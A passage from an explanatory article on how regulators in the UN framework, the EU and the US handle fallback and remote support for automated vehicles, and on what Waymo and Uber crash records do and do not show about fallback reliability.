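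The power cut exposed another omission in the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* reports that the regulation refers to remote support 19 times but defines only the remote termination of a feature. At a meeting in October 2026, the UK suggested that new requirements might cover how a car behaves when expected remote support doesn't arrive, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a rule would be directly relevant to the December backlog. At the same meeting, Canada and several European countries proposed that the car give up control gradually as the user takes over, and be able to take it back if the user isn't driving safely. The gradual handover resembles the blending that engineers tested on the F-16, and is consistent with the evidence that people need time to steady their steering.

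The EU has more specific rules for one narrow use, automated valet parking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a car that detects damage to itself to go directly to a minimal risk condition, which it may leave if a person switches to manual mode and drives. This is easy to require in a car park, where the speed limit for these cars is 30 km/h (19 mph) and a stopped car endangers few people.

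The United States has no comparable federal requirement yet. It belongs to the agreement behind the global regulation, but a country that can't adopt such a regulation may give written reasons instead, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. In July 2026, NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) announced that work on performance requirements had begun. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop a national standard. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on remote assistance and behaviour after a crash, and will take comments until July 2027. It has withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake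 Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For now, American manufacturers largely decide how their cars should fall back, and NHTSA can order or negotiate changes when it finds a defect.

### What crash records show about fallbacks

None of these cases shows that driverless cars are more dangerous overall than cars driven by people. Human drivers also hit pedestrians and block junctions in power cuts, and one of them, who fled, struck the pedestrian in San Francisco first. A fair comparison needs crash rates per mile for both on similar roads.

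Waymo cited more than 100 million driverless miles and a record of improving road safety in its account of the outage. A study by its researchers (Kusano et al., 2025) compared 56.7 million of those miles with human benchmarks and found 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury. Although the study comes from the company, the difference is large enough that a moderate bias in the benchmark wouldn't remove it. The evidence on deaths is necessarily weaker because they are rare. American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and even no deaths over that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three per 100 million miles.

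A good crash record is weak evidence of how well the fallback works, because cars drive most miles without using it. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle ran into the test car. Uber's cars had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Those figures could have reassured a manager who didn't know that the car would delay braking for a second in an emergency.

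Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as an ambulance stuck behind a row of stationary taxis. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, has asked NHTSA to require companies to report the miles their systems drive and to state in each incident report whether the car began a minimal risk manoeuvre or used remote assistance. Regulators would also have to know how many times a fallback worked to calculate how often it fails when a car needs it.
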